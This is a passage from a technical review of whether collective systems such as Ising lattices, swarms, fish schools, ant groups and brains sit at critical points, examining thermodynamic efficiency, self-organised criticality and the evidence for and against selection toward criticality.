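For a single pair of spins, $\langle X\rangle=\tanh J$ and $\mathrm{Var}(X)=1-\tanh^2 J$. At $J=0.5$ the mean is 0.46 and the variance 0.79, so the efficiency is 0.85 nats per $kT$. It falls to 0.55 at $J=1$ and 0.15 at $J=2$, because two spins that already agree reliably have little room for more order. The efficiency of an isolated pair does not peak at any intermediate coupling, so a peak in a larger group must come from the interaction of many members.

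The same quantity has a second form, based on Fisher information. Fisher information measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to a parameter:

$$I(J) = \sum_x p(x;J)\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(x;J)}{\partial J}\right)^2$$

Here $\ln p = JX-\ln Z$, whose derivative is $X-\langle X\rangle$, so the Fisher information is simply $\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The mean $\langle X\rangle$ is zero at $J=0$ and grows at the rate $I(J)$. One can therefore write

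$$\eta(J) = \frac{J\,I(J)}{\int_{J^*}^{J} I(J')\,dJ'}$$

with $J^*=0$. The lower limit $J^*$ is the zero-response point, the value of the control parameter at which a small change involves no work.

Chen, Ay and Prokopenko use this form in *Generalising thermodynamic efficiency of interactions* to describe efficiency from an observer's point of view. High Fisher information lets an observer infer the hidden coupling $J$ precisely from the group's behaviour. With one snapshot of 2,500 spins, the best possible estimate of $J$ has a standard error of about 0.006 at the critical point and 0.13 at $J=1$, where nearly every snapshot looks the same.

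### The principle of super-efficiency

Chen and Prokopenko use the measure to explain why groups should be critical. Their principle of super-efficiency holds that self-organising groups strive to gain the most predictability per unit of work, and that they achieve this at the critical point. A group with a fixed energy budget gains the most order there, and a group that needs a fixed amount of order does the least work to get it.

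They expect groups to do this for general reasons. Animals that use less energy to coordinate have more left for survival and reproduction, people use mental shortcuts to save effort, and societies benefit from reforms that consume fewer resources. They also cite measurements of energy use in starlings and ants, but most of the support comes from three simulations.

The measure originated in *Thermodynamics and computation during collective motion near criticality*, where Crosato, Spinney and colleagues (2017) simulated a swarm of 512 particles that move at constant speed in three dimensions, align with their nearest neighbours and keep a certain distance from them. The researchers raised the alignment strength from 0.001 to 0.2 in steps of 0.001, with 100 runs at each step. With 20 neighbours per particle, the swarm changed from disordered to coherent motion at about 0.075. Both the Fisher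 information and the entropy reduction per unit of work rose steeply there.

Crosato and colleagues sorted the direction of each particle, relative to the average direction of those around it, into bins of 4 degrees. They then computed the entropy of that single direction rather than the configuration entropy of the whole swarm. This simplification is sensible because nobody could estimate the probabilities of all the arrangements of 512 particles, but it omits the correlations between distant particles, which are supposed to make the critical point special.

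*Thermodynamic efficiency of contagions* (Harding, Nigmatullin and Prokopenko, 2018) applies the measure to an epidemic in which people recover without lasting immunity. A healthy person with $r$ infected contacts catches the disease with probability $1-(1-\nu)^r$ at each step, so three infected contacts and a transmission probability $\nu$ of 0.1 give a risk of 27%. Unlike the influence between spins, infection works in one direction only, because a healthy person does not cure an infected one. Harding and colleagues therefore constructed an approximate equilibrium distribution, assuming that the number of infected people is independent of the number of links along which the disease can spread. The efficiency was highest at the epidemic threshold.

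According to Chen and Prokopenko, this benefits either a health service that pushes transmission down through the threshold or a pathogen that evolves upwards through it. The second reading is hard to accept. Below the threshold the disease dies out and everybody is healthy, so the configuration entropy is close to zero. A pathogen that crosses the threshold makes people's states less predictable, so it ends up worse off if predictability is the benefit.

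The third model, from *On critical dynamics and thermodynamic efficiency of urban transformations* (Crosato, Nigmatullin and Prokopenko, 2018), is of Greater Sydney. It has two time scales, with people and income redistributing quickly while the suburbs change slowly as they compete. The control parameter is how much people value an attractive suburb relative to the cost of travelling to it. Efficiency peaked where the city switches between one dominant centre and several.

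No one can directly measure the work of changing a city population's taste in suburbs. Researchers calculate it from the Fisher information, and therefore from the same probability distributions as the order. Two flocks with identical statistics would get the same score even if the birds in one burned twice as much fat. The work is physical in a magnet, but it is an analogy in a swarm, an epidemic or a city, and the original objection about missing energy costs applies there too.

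### How sharp is the peak?

Chen and Prokopenko claim that the efficiency of the two-dimensional Ising model grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical point, as $0.44/|J-J_c|$. If so, a group that moved ten times closer to the critical point would become ten times more efficient.

Nigmatullin and Prokopenko derived the inverse-distance law in *Thermodynamic Efficiency of Interactions in Self-Organizing Systems*. Every control parameter has a conjugate quantity, whose average gives the work per unit change in the parameter. The conjugate quantity is the alignment sum for the coupling strength and the magnetisation for an external magnetic field. If it shrinks to zero as a power of the distance to the critical point, dividing by it produces the inverse-distance law.

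They confirmed this for the Curie–Weiss model, in which every spin interacts equally weakly with every other. With $kT=1$ its critical coupling is 1, and just above it the square of the magnetisation is $m^2\approx 3(J-1)$. The work per unit of $J$ is $m^2/2$ for each spin, or $\tfrac32(J-1)$. The entropy per spin falls by $m^2/2$ as well, which is a rate of $\tfrac32$ per unit of $J$. The ratio is therefore

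$$\eta = \frac{3/2}{\tfrac32\,(J-1)} = \frac{1}{J-1}$$

This gives 100 at 1% above the critical point and 1,000 at 0.1% above it. Below the critical point both rates are zero, but with a tiny magnetic field the ratio becomes $2/(1-J)$.

The derivation works because each spin interacts equally with every other, so the average pair is uncorrelated until the whole group magnetises. In the two-dimensional model, each spin tends to align with its four neighbours long before the lattice as a whole magnetises. At the critical point, the average correlation between neighbours is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.707. There are two neighbouring pairs per site, so the work per unit of $J$ is 1.414 per site rather than zero.

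The numerator still diverges, but only slowly. According to the exact solution for an infinite lattice, the variance of the alignment sum per site grows as $(8/\pi)\ln(1/|J-J_c|)$, so close to the critical point

$$\eta \approx 0.79\,\ln\frac{1}{|J-J_c|} - 1.14$$

| Distance from $J_c$ | Inverse-distance law | Full expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 441 | 4.3 |
| 0.000001 | 441,000 | 9.8 |

Appendix E of the primer's preprint shows where the two differ. Chen and Prokopenko replace the free energy with its singular part, which is proportional to $(J-J_c)^2\ln|J-J_c|$. The singular part determines how the entropy changes near the critical point, so their numerator is right. But the slope of the singular part vanishes at $J_c$, whereas the slope of the full free energy does not, so they discard nearly all of the denominator. The inverse-distance law follows from dividing by what is left. The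 published version repeats the law.

A simulation could settle this without the algebra. The peak has a limited height in a finite lattice. Doubling the lattice's width should roughly double that height if the inverse-distance law holds, but add only about 0.55 if the growth is logarithmic.

The law holds in two dimensions when the magnetic field is the control parameter, at least on the ordered side, because the magnetisation vanishes at the critical point. For the coupling strength, which is the natural parameter for a flock, the efficiency peaks in the right place but at a much lower value than claimed. It is 1.9 at $J=0.4$ and 4.7 at $J=0.44$, so a group that stayed 10% below the critical coupling would forgo rather little. Selection would strongly favour groups near the critical point if the efficiency there were several hundred.

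### Where the work is counted from

The formulas so far set the zero-response point at $J^*=0$, as Chen, Ay and Prokopenko do for a lattice without a magnetic field. Crosato and colleagues put it at infinite alignment strength, arguing that perfectly aligned particles have nothing left to change. The primer uses their choice and approximates infinity with $J^*=10$ in its simulation.

This choice is equivalent to choosing the zero of energy. With $J^*=0$, an aligned pair has energy $-J$ and a misaligned pair $+J$. Strengthening the coupling of a mostly aligned group then lowers its energy, so the quantity meant to be work spent is actually work given out by the group. Nigmatullin and Prokopenko allow for this by writing of work "done/extracted". With $J^*$ at infinity, an aligned pair has zero energy and a misaligned pair has energy $2J$. Strengthening the coupling then takes work in proportion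 to the number of misaligned pairs, which fits the idea of work spent much better.

Both versions give every configuration the same probability, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the group. Yet they give opposite results when the coupling is strong. A fully aligned lattice has an energy of $-2J$ per site, and turning over one spin breaks four pairs and costs $8J$, so

$$\frac{\ln Z}{N} \approx 2J + e^{-8J}$$

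where $N$ is the number of sites. Differentiating once gives a mean alignment sum of $2-8e^{-8J}$ per site, and differentiating twice gives a variance of $64e^{-8J}$. Counted from $J=0$, the efficiency is

$$\eta \approx \frac{64J\,e^{-8J}}{2} = 32J\,e^{-8J}$$

which quickly falls to zero. Counted from infinite coupling, the denominator is the distance of the mean from its maximum of 2, and

$$\eta \approx \frac{64J\,e^{-8J}}{8e^{-8J}} = 8J$$

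which rises without limit. The exact solution gives these values for an infinite lattice:

| $J$ | $\eta$ counted from $J=0$ | $\eta$ counted from infinite $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.95 | 2.41 |
| 0.44 | 4.68 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 5.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 5.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 6.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 8.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.0003 | 12.0 |

In the right-hand column, the efficiency has only a local peak at the critical point. In a lattice of 50 by 50 sites that peak is roughly 8, so the efficiency returns to the same level by $J=1$ and keeps rising. A group that maximised this version would strengthen its coupling without limit.

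Efficiency nevertheless peaked near the critical point in Chen and Prokopenko's simulation, which uses this version. Sampling may be the reason. Chen and Prokopenko estimated the entropy from the final snapshots of 100 runs, which contain 250,000 spins in total. At $J=1.5$ only about one spin in 160,000 is misaligned, so the numerator depends on one or two spins. They mention that their efficiency values are noisier than those of the other measures.

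The rise may not affect swarms, because headings vary continuously whereas a spin has only two states. In the simplest case, a single heading in three dimensions pulled towards a fixed direction with strength $J$, the efficiency counted from infinity levels off at 1. The peak that Crosato and colleagues reported could therefore be genuine, even though they counted from infinite alignment.

### A good place to change, or a good place to stay?

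Even a sharp peak at the critical point would leave a gap in the argument for super-efficiency, because Nigmatullin and Prokopenko define the measure for perturbations "rather than states or regimes". A high value at the critical point means that the next small increase in coupling brings a lot of order for little work. That is a reason to make the increase and move past the critical point rather than stay there.

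One way to repair this is to compare totals. If a group starts from $J=0$, the ratio of its total gain in order to the total work (in the version with $J^*=0$) begins at 1, reaches a maximum of about 1.74 near $J=0.46$ and then declines. A group maximizing this ratio would therefore stop just above the critical point, which seems a better argument for the principle than the one based on small changes. But this argument also depends on the choice of zero for the energy. If misaligned pairs carry the energy, the ratio rises steadily towards 1 and is highest at complete order.

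### Several control parameters at once

An animal in a group can adjust more than one thing, for example how closely it aligns and how strongly it responds to a landmark. Chen, Ay and Prokopenko extend the measure to this case. For an Ising model with coupling $J$ and an external field $h$, the efficiency of changing $J$ becomes

$$\eta(J) = \frac{J\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+h\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,M)}{\langle X\rangle}$$

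where $M$ is the sum of all the spins. The covariance appears because stronger coupling also makes the spins follow the field more closely, which adds to the order.

They also define a directional efficiency for changing several parameters together in fixed proportions. It is the entropy reduction along that direction divided by the work. If one measures the distance between parameter settings by how easily an observer could detect the change, as in the natural gradient of Zahedi and colleagues, entropy falls fastest when all the parameters grow in proportion to their current values. For a magnet, this is the same as cooling it. The steepest direction is not necessarily the most efficient, since it may also require the most work.

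Chen, Ay and Prokopenko tested the formulas on a lattice of 50 by 50 sites, with 500 runs for each combination of $J$ and $h$. Without a field, the efficiency of changing $J$ peaked at the critical coupling whether they calculated it from fluctuations, from Fisher information or directly from the entropy. The Fisher version gave much higher values than the other two and depended more on the size of the lattice. The simulation confirms where the peak is, but they varied $J$ in steps of 0.05, which is too coarse to show how the efficiency grows close to it.

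The efficiency of changing the field, by contrast, is zero divided by zero at $h=0$, because neither the entropy nor the free energy responds to a small change in the field there. With strong coupling, the magnetisation also jumps from one direction to the other at this point.

### Groups that constantly use energy

All of this assumes equilibrium, but a flock is far from equilibrium because its members burn energy to keep flying. Chen and Prokopenko (2026) computed the efficiency for two models that a constant drive keeps out of equilibrium.

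The persistent Ising model adds a constant $E_0$ to the energy cost of every spin flip, whichever way the spin turns. If $E_0$ is negative, the spins are restless. At $J=1$ a spin that agrees with all four neighbours flips with a probability of 0.03% in the ordinary model but 1.8% when $E_0=-4$. A positive $E_0$ makes the spins sluggish. Chen and Prokopenko located the critical coupling for five strengths of the drive:

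| Drive $E_0$ | Critical coupling |
|---|---|
| −4 | 1.23 |
| −2 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.22 |

The efficiency peaked near the critical coupling in every case. Restless spins need nearly three times the usual coupling to become ordered, and their efficiency peaked at a correspondingly higher coupling.

In the active Ising model, whose spins sit on moving particles, a travelling band of aligned particles forms at a coupling of about 1.592, given an average of three particles per site and strong self-propulsion. At about 2.3 the band dissolves and the particles spread out evenly, still aligned. The efficiency peaked when the band formed. It had a kink when the band dissolved, because the group loses spatial order there even though its coupling is stronger.

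This result supports a link between efficiency and phase transitions, but not necessarily between efficiency and criticality. Earlier work on the model compared the band's formation to the separation of a liquid from its vapour, which is normally an abrupt transition rather than a continuous one with a critical point. If abrupt transitions also produce a peak, high efficiency is not unique to critical groups.

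The fluctuation form assumes that a system's spontaneous fluctuations determine how it responds to a small push, which is true in equilibrium but not generally in the driven models. Chen and Prokopenko measured the response in these models directly and compared it with the value predicted from fluctuations. The prediction was too high with restless spins, since much of their flipping did not produce order, and slightly too low with sluggish spins. In the active model it was too high except in a narrow range around the transition, and a strong external field reduced the gap by holding the spins in place. Estimating the efficiency of a real flock from its fluctuations alone could therefore give the wrong value, though in these models the peak would still be in about the right place.

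The work in these calculations is still only the work of changing $J$, so the ratio leaves out the energy that the drive consumes. Chen and Prokopenko calculated that energy use separately, as the rate at which the system produces entropy in its surroundings. For $E_0=-4$, this rate was highest at a coupling of about 0.98, before the transition at 1.23, and it dropped sharply as the spins became ordered. In this model, a group would therefore use less energy by going past the critical point than by staying there.

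Chen and Prokopenko list several further limits. Both drives are constant, all the members are identical, and the results apply only after the system reaches a steady state, so they do not cover a flock reacting to a falcon. The calculation also needs an energy function that all the members share. No such function exists when influence runs one way, as when a bird follows those ahead of it and they ignore it. The work would then have to be calculated from the energy changes of the individual members.

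## The case that groups become ordered without maximising any utility

A physicist can bring a magnet to a peak of thermodynamic efficiency by holding it at its critical temperature, but the magnet is not maximising efficiency and gains nothing from being at the peak. Sceptics argue that even if a flock, a school of fish or a brain sits exactly where some measure is highest, that measure may have had nothing to do with how it got there.

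A peak at the critical point is especially weak evidence of a purpose, because many quantities peak there at once. In the Ising model these include the correlation length, the susceptibility and the Fisher information. *Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle* reports that mutual information also peaks in several standard models of neurons, at the parameter values where their behaviour changes qualitatively. The paper proposes maximal information processing as a principle of neural function. But if a brain turned out to be critical, proponents of any of these quantities could cite that as evidence that the brain maximises it.

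### Self-organised criticality and the forest-fire model

Sceptics also need to explain how a group could become critical without benefiting from it. In 1987, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld used a model of a sandpile to propose a mechanism called self-organised criticality. Grains arrive one at a time and steepen the slope until an avalanche carries some away. The slow build-up and sudden release keep the pile near the slope at which avalanches of every size occur.

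The forest-fire model of Drossel and Schwabl works in a similar way. Each site of a square grid is empty or holds a tree, and four rules apply at every step:

1. A tree grows on an empty site with probability $p$.
2. Lightning ignites a tree with a much smaller probability $f$.
3. A tree catches fire if one of its neighbours is burning.
4. A burning tree turns into an empty site.

When trees are sparse, fires stay small and the forest thickens until clusters of trees span the grid and one lightning strike can burn down a whole cluster. This requires separate time scales, because a fire must burn out before new trees grow, and many trees must grow between strikes.

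The average size of a fire follows from simple bookkeeping. If trees cover a fraction $\rho$ of the sites, then $p(1-\rho)$ trees grow per site at each step and lightning starts $f\rho$ fires. In a steady state the fires must consume what grows, so the average fire burns

$$\bar{s} = \frac{p}{f}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

trees. If trees cover 40% of the sites and $p$ is a thousand times $f$, that is 1,500 trees. Neither the trees nor the forest benefit from such fires. Chen and Prokopenko object that self-organised criticality explains how a system becomes critical but not why this is good for it. A sceptic can reply that it may not be good for it at all.

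It is doubtful whether the forest is critical, though. Drossel and Schwabl derived scaling laws for it in *Scaling laws and simulation results for the self-organized critical forest-fire model*, and exact results establish that it is critical in one dimension. Larger simulations in two dimensions contradicted these laws. Grassberger's *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model* notes that most patches are not at the density where fire only just spreads. Pruessner and Jensen found in *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model* that its cluster sizes clearly violate simple scaling. According to *Self-organization without conservation* (2009), the apparent power laws hold over a few orders of magnitude and then fail.

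This is a limited problem for the sceptic, because data from animals also rarely cover more than a few factors of ten. Palmieri and Jensen (2017), in *The Forest Fire Model Revisited*, even suggest that this flaw makes the model useful, because the model fluctuates near criticality much as rainfall and brain activity seem to.

A bigger problem is that nobody has identified a mechanism in flocks that corresponds to growth and lightning in the forest. In brains, changes in synaptic strength could be that mechanism. But evolution might have kept such a mechanism because critical brains work better, so explaining criticality by a mechanism is compatible with explaining it by a benefit. The forest shows that a system can get close to criticality without a utility, but not that flocks and brains do.

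### Groups that only look critical

Some groups may not be near a critical point. Suppose 100 fish ignore one another but all respond to the light. In dim light each turns left with a probability of 0.9, in bright light with a probability of 0.1, and the light is dim half the time. The number of fish turning left then has a variance of 1,609, compared with 25 if each fish turned left independently with a probability of 0.5. The variance per fish also grows with the size of the school, as it would if the susceptibility diverged, so an observer who cannot see the light would conclude that the fish interact strongly.

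The same problem affects a more general sign of criticality, Zipf's law, under which the second most common state of a system is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Mora and Bialek argue in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) that the law is a signature of criticality because it corresponds to an infinite specific heat in physics. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta reply in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013) that a hidden variable shared by many units produces the law without anyone tuning a parameter. According to *On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013), researchers can also produce the law themselves by choosing to record the most informative variables.

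Fitting a model to data also creates a bias towards critical points. *Information-based fitness and the emergence of criticality in living systems* (Hidalgo, Grilli and colleagues, 2013) cites Mastromatteo and Marsili's finding that models near a critical point can produce many more distinguishable outputs than models elsewhere. In the Ising lattice of 2,500 spins, an interval of width 0.1 in $J$ around the critical point contains about a dozen couplings that an observer could tell apart from one snapshot, compared with less than one in an interval of the same width around $J=1$. If behaviours were drawn at random from the distinguishable ones, most of the fitted models would therefore be near the critical point.

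Calvo, Martorell and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Scaling in Human Brain Dynamics Despite Latent Variables*, show how much this kind of problem can matter in practice. They analysed brain scans of 136 resting people, each with 652 images of 183 brain regions. For single participants, their method estimated the strength of interaction between regions at 0.98, on a scale where 1 is critical. When they shifted each region's record in time by a random amount, which destroys any real interaction between regions, the estimate fell only to 0.96.

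The reason is that activity in each region changes slowly, over about 15 seconds. A 15-minute scan therefore contains only about 60 independent observations, too few to tell whether 183 regions are interacting or drifting independently. When Calvo and colleagues joined the scans of all the participants, the estimate was 0.88 for the real data and 0.01 for the shifted data. So the regions do interact, at somewhat below the critical strength.

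However, describing a system with hidden variables doesn't prove that it isn't critical. Crosser and Brinkman (2025), in *Responses to transient perturbation can distinguish intrinsic from latent criticality*, point out that one can rewrite the Ising model itself as independent spins that respond to hidden variables. They find it more useful to ask whether the neurons generate the criticality or get it from their input.

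Crosser and Brinkman simulated 15,625 neurons with an external input that could also be critical. Correlations in the ongoing activity decayed slowly whenever either the neurons or the input was near its critical point, so the correlations could not distinguish the two cases. The researchers then gave all the neurons a sudden push. The activity returned slowly to normal only if the neurons themselves were near criticality, because averaging over many pushes cancels the influence of the input. The test needs many repetitions (400 in this study), and real neurons have less regular connections than the simulated ones.

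### Starlings and ants

Chen and Prokopenko cite two findings about starlings as evidence for their principle of super-efficiency. Cavagna and colleagues found long-range correlation in flocks over Rome, though its link to criticality is disputed. Friman and colleagues found that starlings in small groups use less energy than starlings flying alone, especially if they keep a steady position behind a leader.

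Even together, these findings do not measure efficiency. They come from different birds in groups of very different sizes, and neither study varied how strongly the birds align while measuring both the order gained and the energy spent. The energy saving in small groups may be purely aerodynamic, since a bird can save energy in another's wake whether or not the group is near a phase transition.

Longhorn crazy ants provide much better evidence of a benefit. They carry food together, and each ant pulls or lifts depending on the forces it feels through the load. For *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues gave wild ants rings of four sizes, coated with cat food and attached to a hinged rod. A robot pushed each load against its direction of motion, imitating an ant that knows the way to the nest. The 577 trials included 31 with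 the smallest groups and 260 with the largest.

Chatterjee and colleagues studied pushes about as strong as two or three ants, comparing the load's position five seconds after the push with its position in runs without a push. Groups of two to four ants reacted but soon lost the new direction, and groups of 50 to 60 mostly carried on as before. The lasting effect was greatest in groups of about 18, the size at which the motion also changes from erratic to ordered. Because only four group sizes were tested, the peak could be at a somewhat smaller or larger size, but their simulations put it at 20.

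So the ants do respond best near the transition. But, as Chatterjee and colleagues say, they don't adjust themselves to get there, because the size of the load determines the size of the group. Evolution may have tuned how readily an ant conforms, so that the transition falls at about 20 ants, the typical group size in nature. Or food that needs about 20 ants may be common. Comparing species that usually carry loads of different sizes would help decide between these explanations.

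### Fish that stay below the critical point

When one fish in a school turns sharply, others may follow in an avalanche. In *Signatures of criticality in turning avalanches of schooling fish* (2023), Puy, Gimeno and colleagues found that the avalanches of freely swimming fish follow power laws that are related to one another as theory predicts. They describe this as a necessary condition for criticality, but it isn't sufficient. *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) also describes such cascades as consistent with dynamics near criticality.

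Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, reached a different result for another behaviour, the sudden startle with which a fish escapes danger. They used recordings of 40 young golden shiners before and after researchers sprayed the water with a substance that injured fish release. A model fitted to these recordings let them calculate how startles would spread if the same school were denser or looser. Their measure of sensitivity is how much further a startle spreads when two fish start it instead of one:

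| School | Typical distance to nearest neighbour (body lengths) | Extra share of the school that startles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 1.23 | 3.5% |
| After the alarm | 0.68 | 5.8% |
| At the critical density | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 20% |

The fish were below the critical point both before and after the alarm. By packing more tightly, they could have become 5.9 times as sensitive before it and 3.4 times as sensitive after it. They did pack more tightly when alarmed, but stopped well short of the critical point.

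Poel and colleagues suggest that false alarms are the reason. A school that reacts strongly to a predator also reacts strongly to a fish that startles without cause, and a fish in a dense school sees less of its surroundings. When they assigned penalties to false alarms and missed predators, the best density depended on how dangerous and how noisy the water was. The critical point was clearly best only for a middle range of penalties. The critical density is extrapolated from the model, and the laboratory fish had never met a predator. Still, it is hard to explain with a forest-fire model why fish move closer to criticality when they smell danger. They seem to be regulating something more than sensitivity.

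Klamser and Romanczuk (2020), in *Collective predator evasion*, tested the supposed benefit more directly in a simulation. A predator hunted 400 prey that swam at half its speed, aligned with their neighbours and fled when it came close. The predator caught the fewest prey when the alignment strength was at its critical value. This looks like a clear success for criticality, until one reads about the control. Klamser and Romanczuk repeated every attack on an identical school whose members did not flee, and calculated

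$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{capture rate of fleeing prey}}{\text{capture rate of non-fleeing prey}}$$

$R$ measures how much fleeing helps the prey. If the predator catches ten non-fleeing prey but only six fleeing ones, $R$ is 0.4. $R$ is highest in strongly ordered schools and has no peak at the critical point. The critical school did best because of its shape and spacing, not because information passed most readily between neighbours there.

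Klamser and Romanczuk also let the alignment strength evolve, with survival as the only measure of fitness. Populations that started at 0, 5 and 10 all settled at about 4.4, far above the critical value of about 0.9. Near the critical point, prey that align more strongly than the rest gather in denser parts of the school, where the predator is less likely to pick any one of them. Selection therefore pushes the population out of the state that is best for the school. The result was the same when they varied the predator, the prey and the environment, though predation was the main selection pressure throughout.

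This is a serious problem for any theory in which unrelated animals maximise a utility of the whole group. Something may still be maximised, since selection in the simulation favours individual survival. Closely related animals such as ants might be different, because what is good for the colony is largely good for each ant's genes.

### The brain as a system that returns to criticality

All the cells in a brain belong to one animal, so this conflict between individual and group hardly arises. The brain also provides the best evidence that a living system returns to criticality after a disturbance. WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) describes how Zhengyu Ma, Keith Hengen and colleagues recorded single neurons in the visual cortex for long periods. When they blocked the animals' sight in one eye, the network moved away from criticality at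 once and came back over 48 hours. The neurons' firing rates fell and recovered more than 30 hours later than the network did, so the network's return to criticality wasn't a by-product of their recovery.

Hengen acknowledges that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". The team relied instead on the exponent relation, which requires the statistics of avalanche size and duration to fit together in a particular way.

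Hengen and Woodrow Shew have since argued, in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, that healthy brains in general tune themselves to criticality. A set point needn't be an optimum, but other experiments connect criticality to performance. Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, altered inhibition between neurons in anaesthetised rats and found that the cortex could register the widest range of whisker stimuli in one particular state. Müller, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Critical dynamics predicts cognitive performance and provides a common framework*, found that people with epilepsy did better on cognitive tests when their brain activity was closer to critical.

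Neuroscientists still disagree about how to interpret these findings. *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (2026) reports that signs of criticality differ between regions of the mouse brain and change with how engaged the animal is in a task. This is hard to reconcile with a single set point, but it would fit a brain that regulates its distance from criticality, as the shiners seem to. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, an editorial by Erdi and Ribeiro (November 2026), still lists what counts as definitive evidence among the open questions. It describes work by Li and colleagues on a simulated network whose scaling exponents shifted a lot with the way the researchers grouped and processed the data, even though the network's dynamics never changed.

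### Agents that evolve towards the critical point

The best theoretical reply to the sceptic comes from Hidalgo and colleagues, who derive criticality from a benefit to the organism. They suppose that a living thing does well if its internal state matches its surroundings, and they measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each agent in their model is a whole network, such as a cell's genes, with its own coupling strength.

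The argument turns on the asymmetry of the divergence. In the example of the turning bird, wrongly assuming equal odds cost 0.53 bits per turn, and wrongly assuming nine left turns in ten cost 0.74. If two agents with these assumptions tried to predict each other, the open-minded one, which assumes equal odds, would do better. For two networks with couplings $J$ and $J+\delta$, the difference in their losses is approximately

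$$D(J+\delta\parallel J) - D(J\parallel J+\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{6}\,I'(J)\,\delta^3$$

where $I'(J)$ is the slope of the Fisher information. The agent with the higher Fisher information loses less, and Fisher information peaks at the critical point.

Hidalgo and colleagues simulated 100 such agents. At each step they drew two at random, and one reproduced while the other died. The agent that better represented its opponent was more likely to reproduce. In the example of the bird, the open-minded agent would win 58% of the time. The population moved to the critical point whether it started in the ordered phase, in the disordered phase or spread over both. In another version, the agents had to match external sources instead of each other. They evolved to near criticality if the sources varied a lot, and specialised away from it if the sources were similar.

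This answers the objection that no known benefit could lead to criticality, but it assumes that fitness is informational. In the version where agents predict each other, it is also hard to see what the population gains. Identical agents predict each other perfectly at any coupling. If their couplings differ slightly, by $\delta$, the average loss is about $\tfrac12 I(J)\delta^2$, which is largest at the critical point. Each agent gains an advantage over its neighbour by moving there, but for a given spread of couplings, they all end up predicting each other less well. The version with varied external sources avoids this problem and is the better argument.

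Klamser and Romanczuk give two reasons why their prey evolved differently from Hidalgo's agents. Each of Hidalgo's agents can be critical by itself, but a single fish cannot, because the transition from disorder to order exists only in a school. The fish also move, so a change in behaviour changes where a fish swims and how exposed it is. Hidalgo's result therefore applies more naturally to a brain or a cell than to a flock.

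### Telling selection from coincidence

An experiment that could decide between these views would have to disturb the quantity that controls the group's order, and not just its current motion. The robot that pushed the ants' load changed their direction but not how strongly they were coupled. Depriving an animal of sight in one eye did change the state of the network, which is why its return to criticality is informative. The researchers would also need to predict in advance where the group will return to, and to change the environment so that rival explanations predict different destinations. A school of fish that meets many harmless disturbances would be a good case:

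| Explanation | After a change in density or coupling | When false alarms become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Slow driving and fast release | Returns at a rate that the driving sets | Stays put unless the driving changes |
| Hidden common input | Need not return, but can still look critical | Changes only if the input does |
| Maximising sensitivity | Returns to the critical point | Stays at the critical point |
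| Balancing false alarms against missed predators | Returns to the density with the best balance | Moves further from the critical point |

The shiners' response to the alarm substance fits the last row best, but Poel and colleagues used existing recordings and did not force the school to a new density to see whether it came back. Ma and colleagues did see a return and could rule out firing rates as the cause. They could not tell which benefit, if any, the network was recovering, because sensitivity, information transmission and Fisher information could all have risen together as it approached the critical point. Separating these would require a system in which they peak at different places.

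## Do the measures favour the same degree of order? A comparison on one model

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from different systems, such as chains of robots for predictive information and simulated fish schools for free energy. Finding out whether the measures disagree requires computing them all on the same system. Chen and Prokopenko did this in their primer with the Ising model, asking which coupling strength $J$ would evolve if each measure in turn were used as the fitness.

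### Spins as agents

Each site of the lattice senses its own energy and either flips its spin or leaves it alone. With four neighbours, the sensor has five possible readings, from $-4J$ if all the neighbours agree with the site to $4J$ if none do, in steps of $2J$. Flipping the spin reverses the sign of the reading.

Chen and Prokopenko simulated a lattice of 50 by 50 sites whose edges wrap around, for values of $J$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.02, with 100 runs for each value. Every run began with all spins aligned, because a random start can get stuck at strong coupling. After 20 million steps, or 8,000 per site, they recorded the next 200,000. At each step the simulation picked one site at random and flipped it with a probability that depends on $\Delta E$, the change in energy that the flip would cause. They tried two standard rules:

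$$p_{\text{Glauber}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta E}} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{Metropolis}} = \min\left(1, e^{-\Delta E}\right)$$

At $J=0.1$, a spin that agrees with all its neighbours flips with probability 31% under the Glauber rule and 45% under the Metropolis rule. At $J=1$, the probability is 0.03% under both. The two rules lead to the same equilibrium distribution over configurations, so nobody could tell from a snapshot of the lattice at equilibrium which rule was used.

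| Measure | Best coupling, Glauber | Best coupling, Metropolis |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive information | Close to critical | Close to zero |
| Empowerment | Strong | Strong |
| Negative free energy | Strong | Strong |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | Close to critical | Close to critical |

The measures therefore favour very different degrees of order. Chen and Prokopenko say their findings reflect "the measures' underlying properties rather than artifacts of a specific model". The model is simple enough to check much of this by hand, and the results make their claim hard to accept.

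### Predictive information depends on the flip rule

As $J$ approaches zero, the neighbours point up or down at random. Of their 16 possible arrangements, 6 are evenly split, 8 are split three to one and 2 are unanimous. The five readings therefore have probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and the entropy of the sensor is

$$H(S) = 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 4 + 2\cdot\tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac38\log_2\tfrac83 \approx 2.03 \text{ bits}$$

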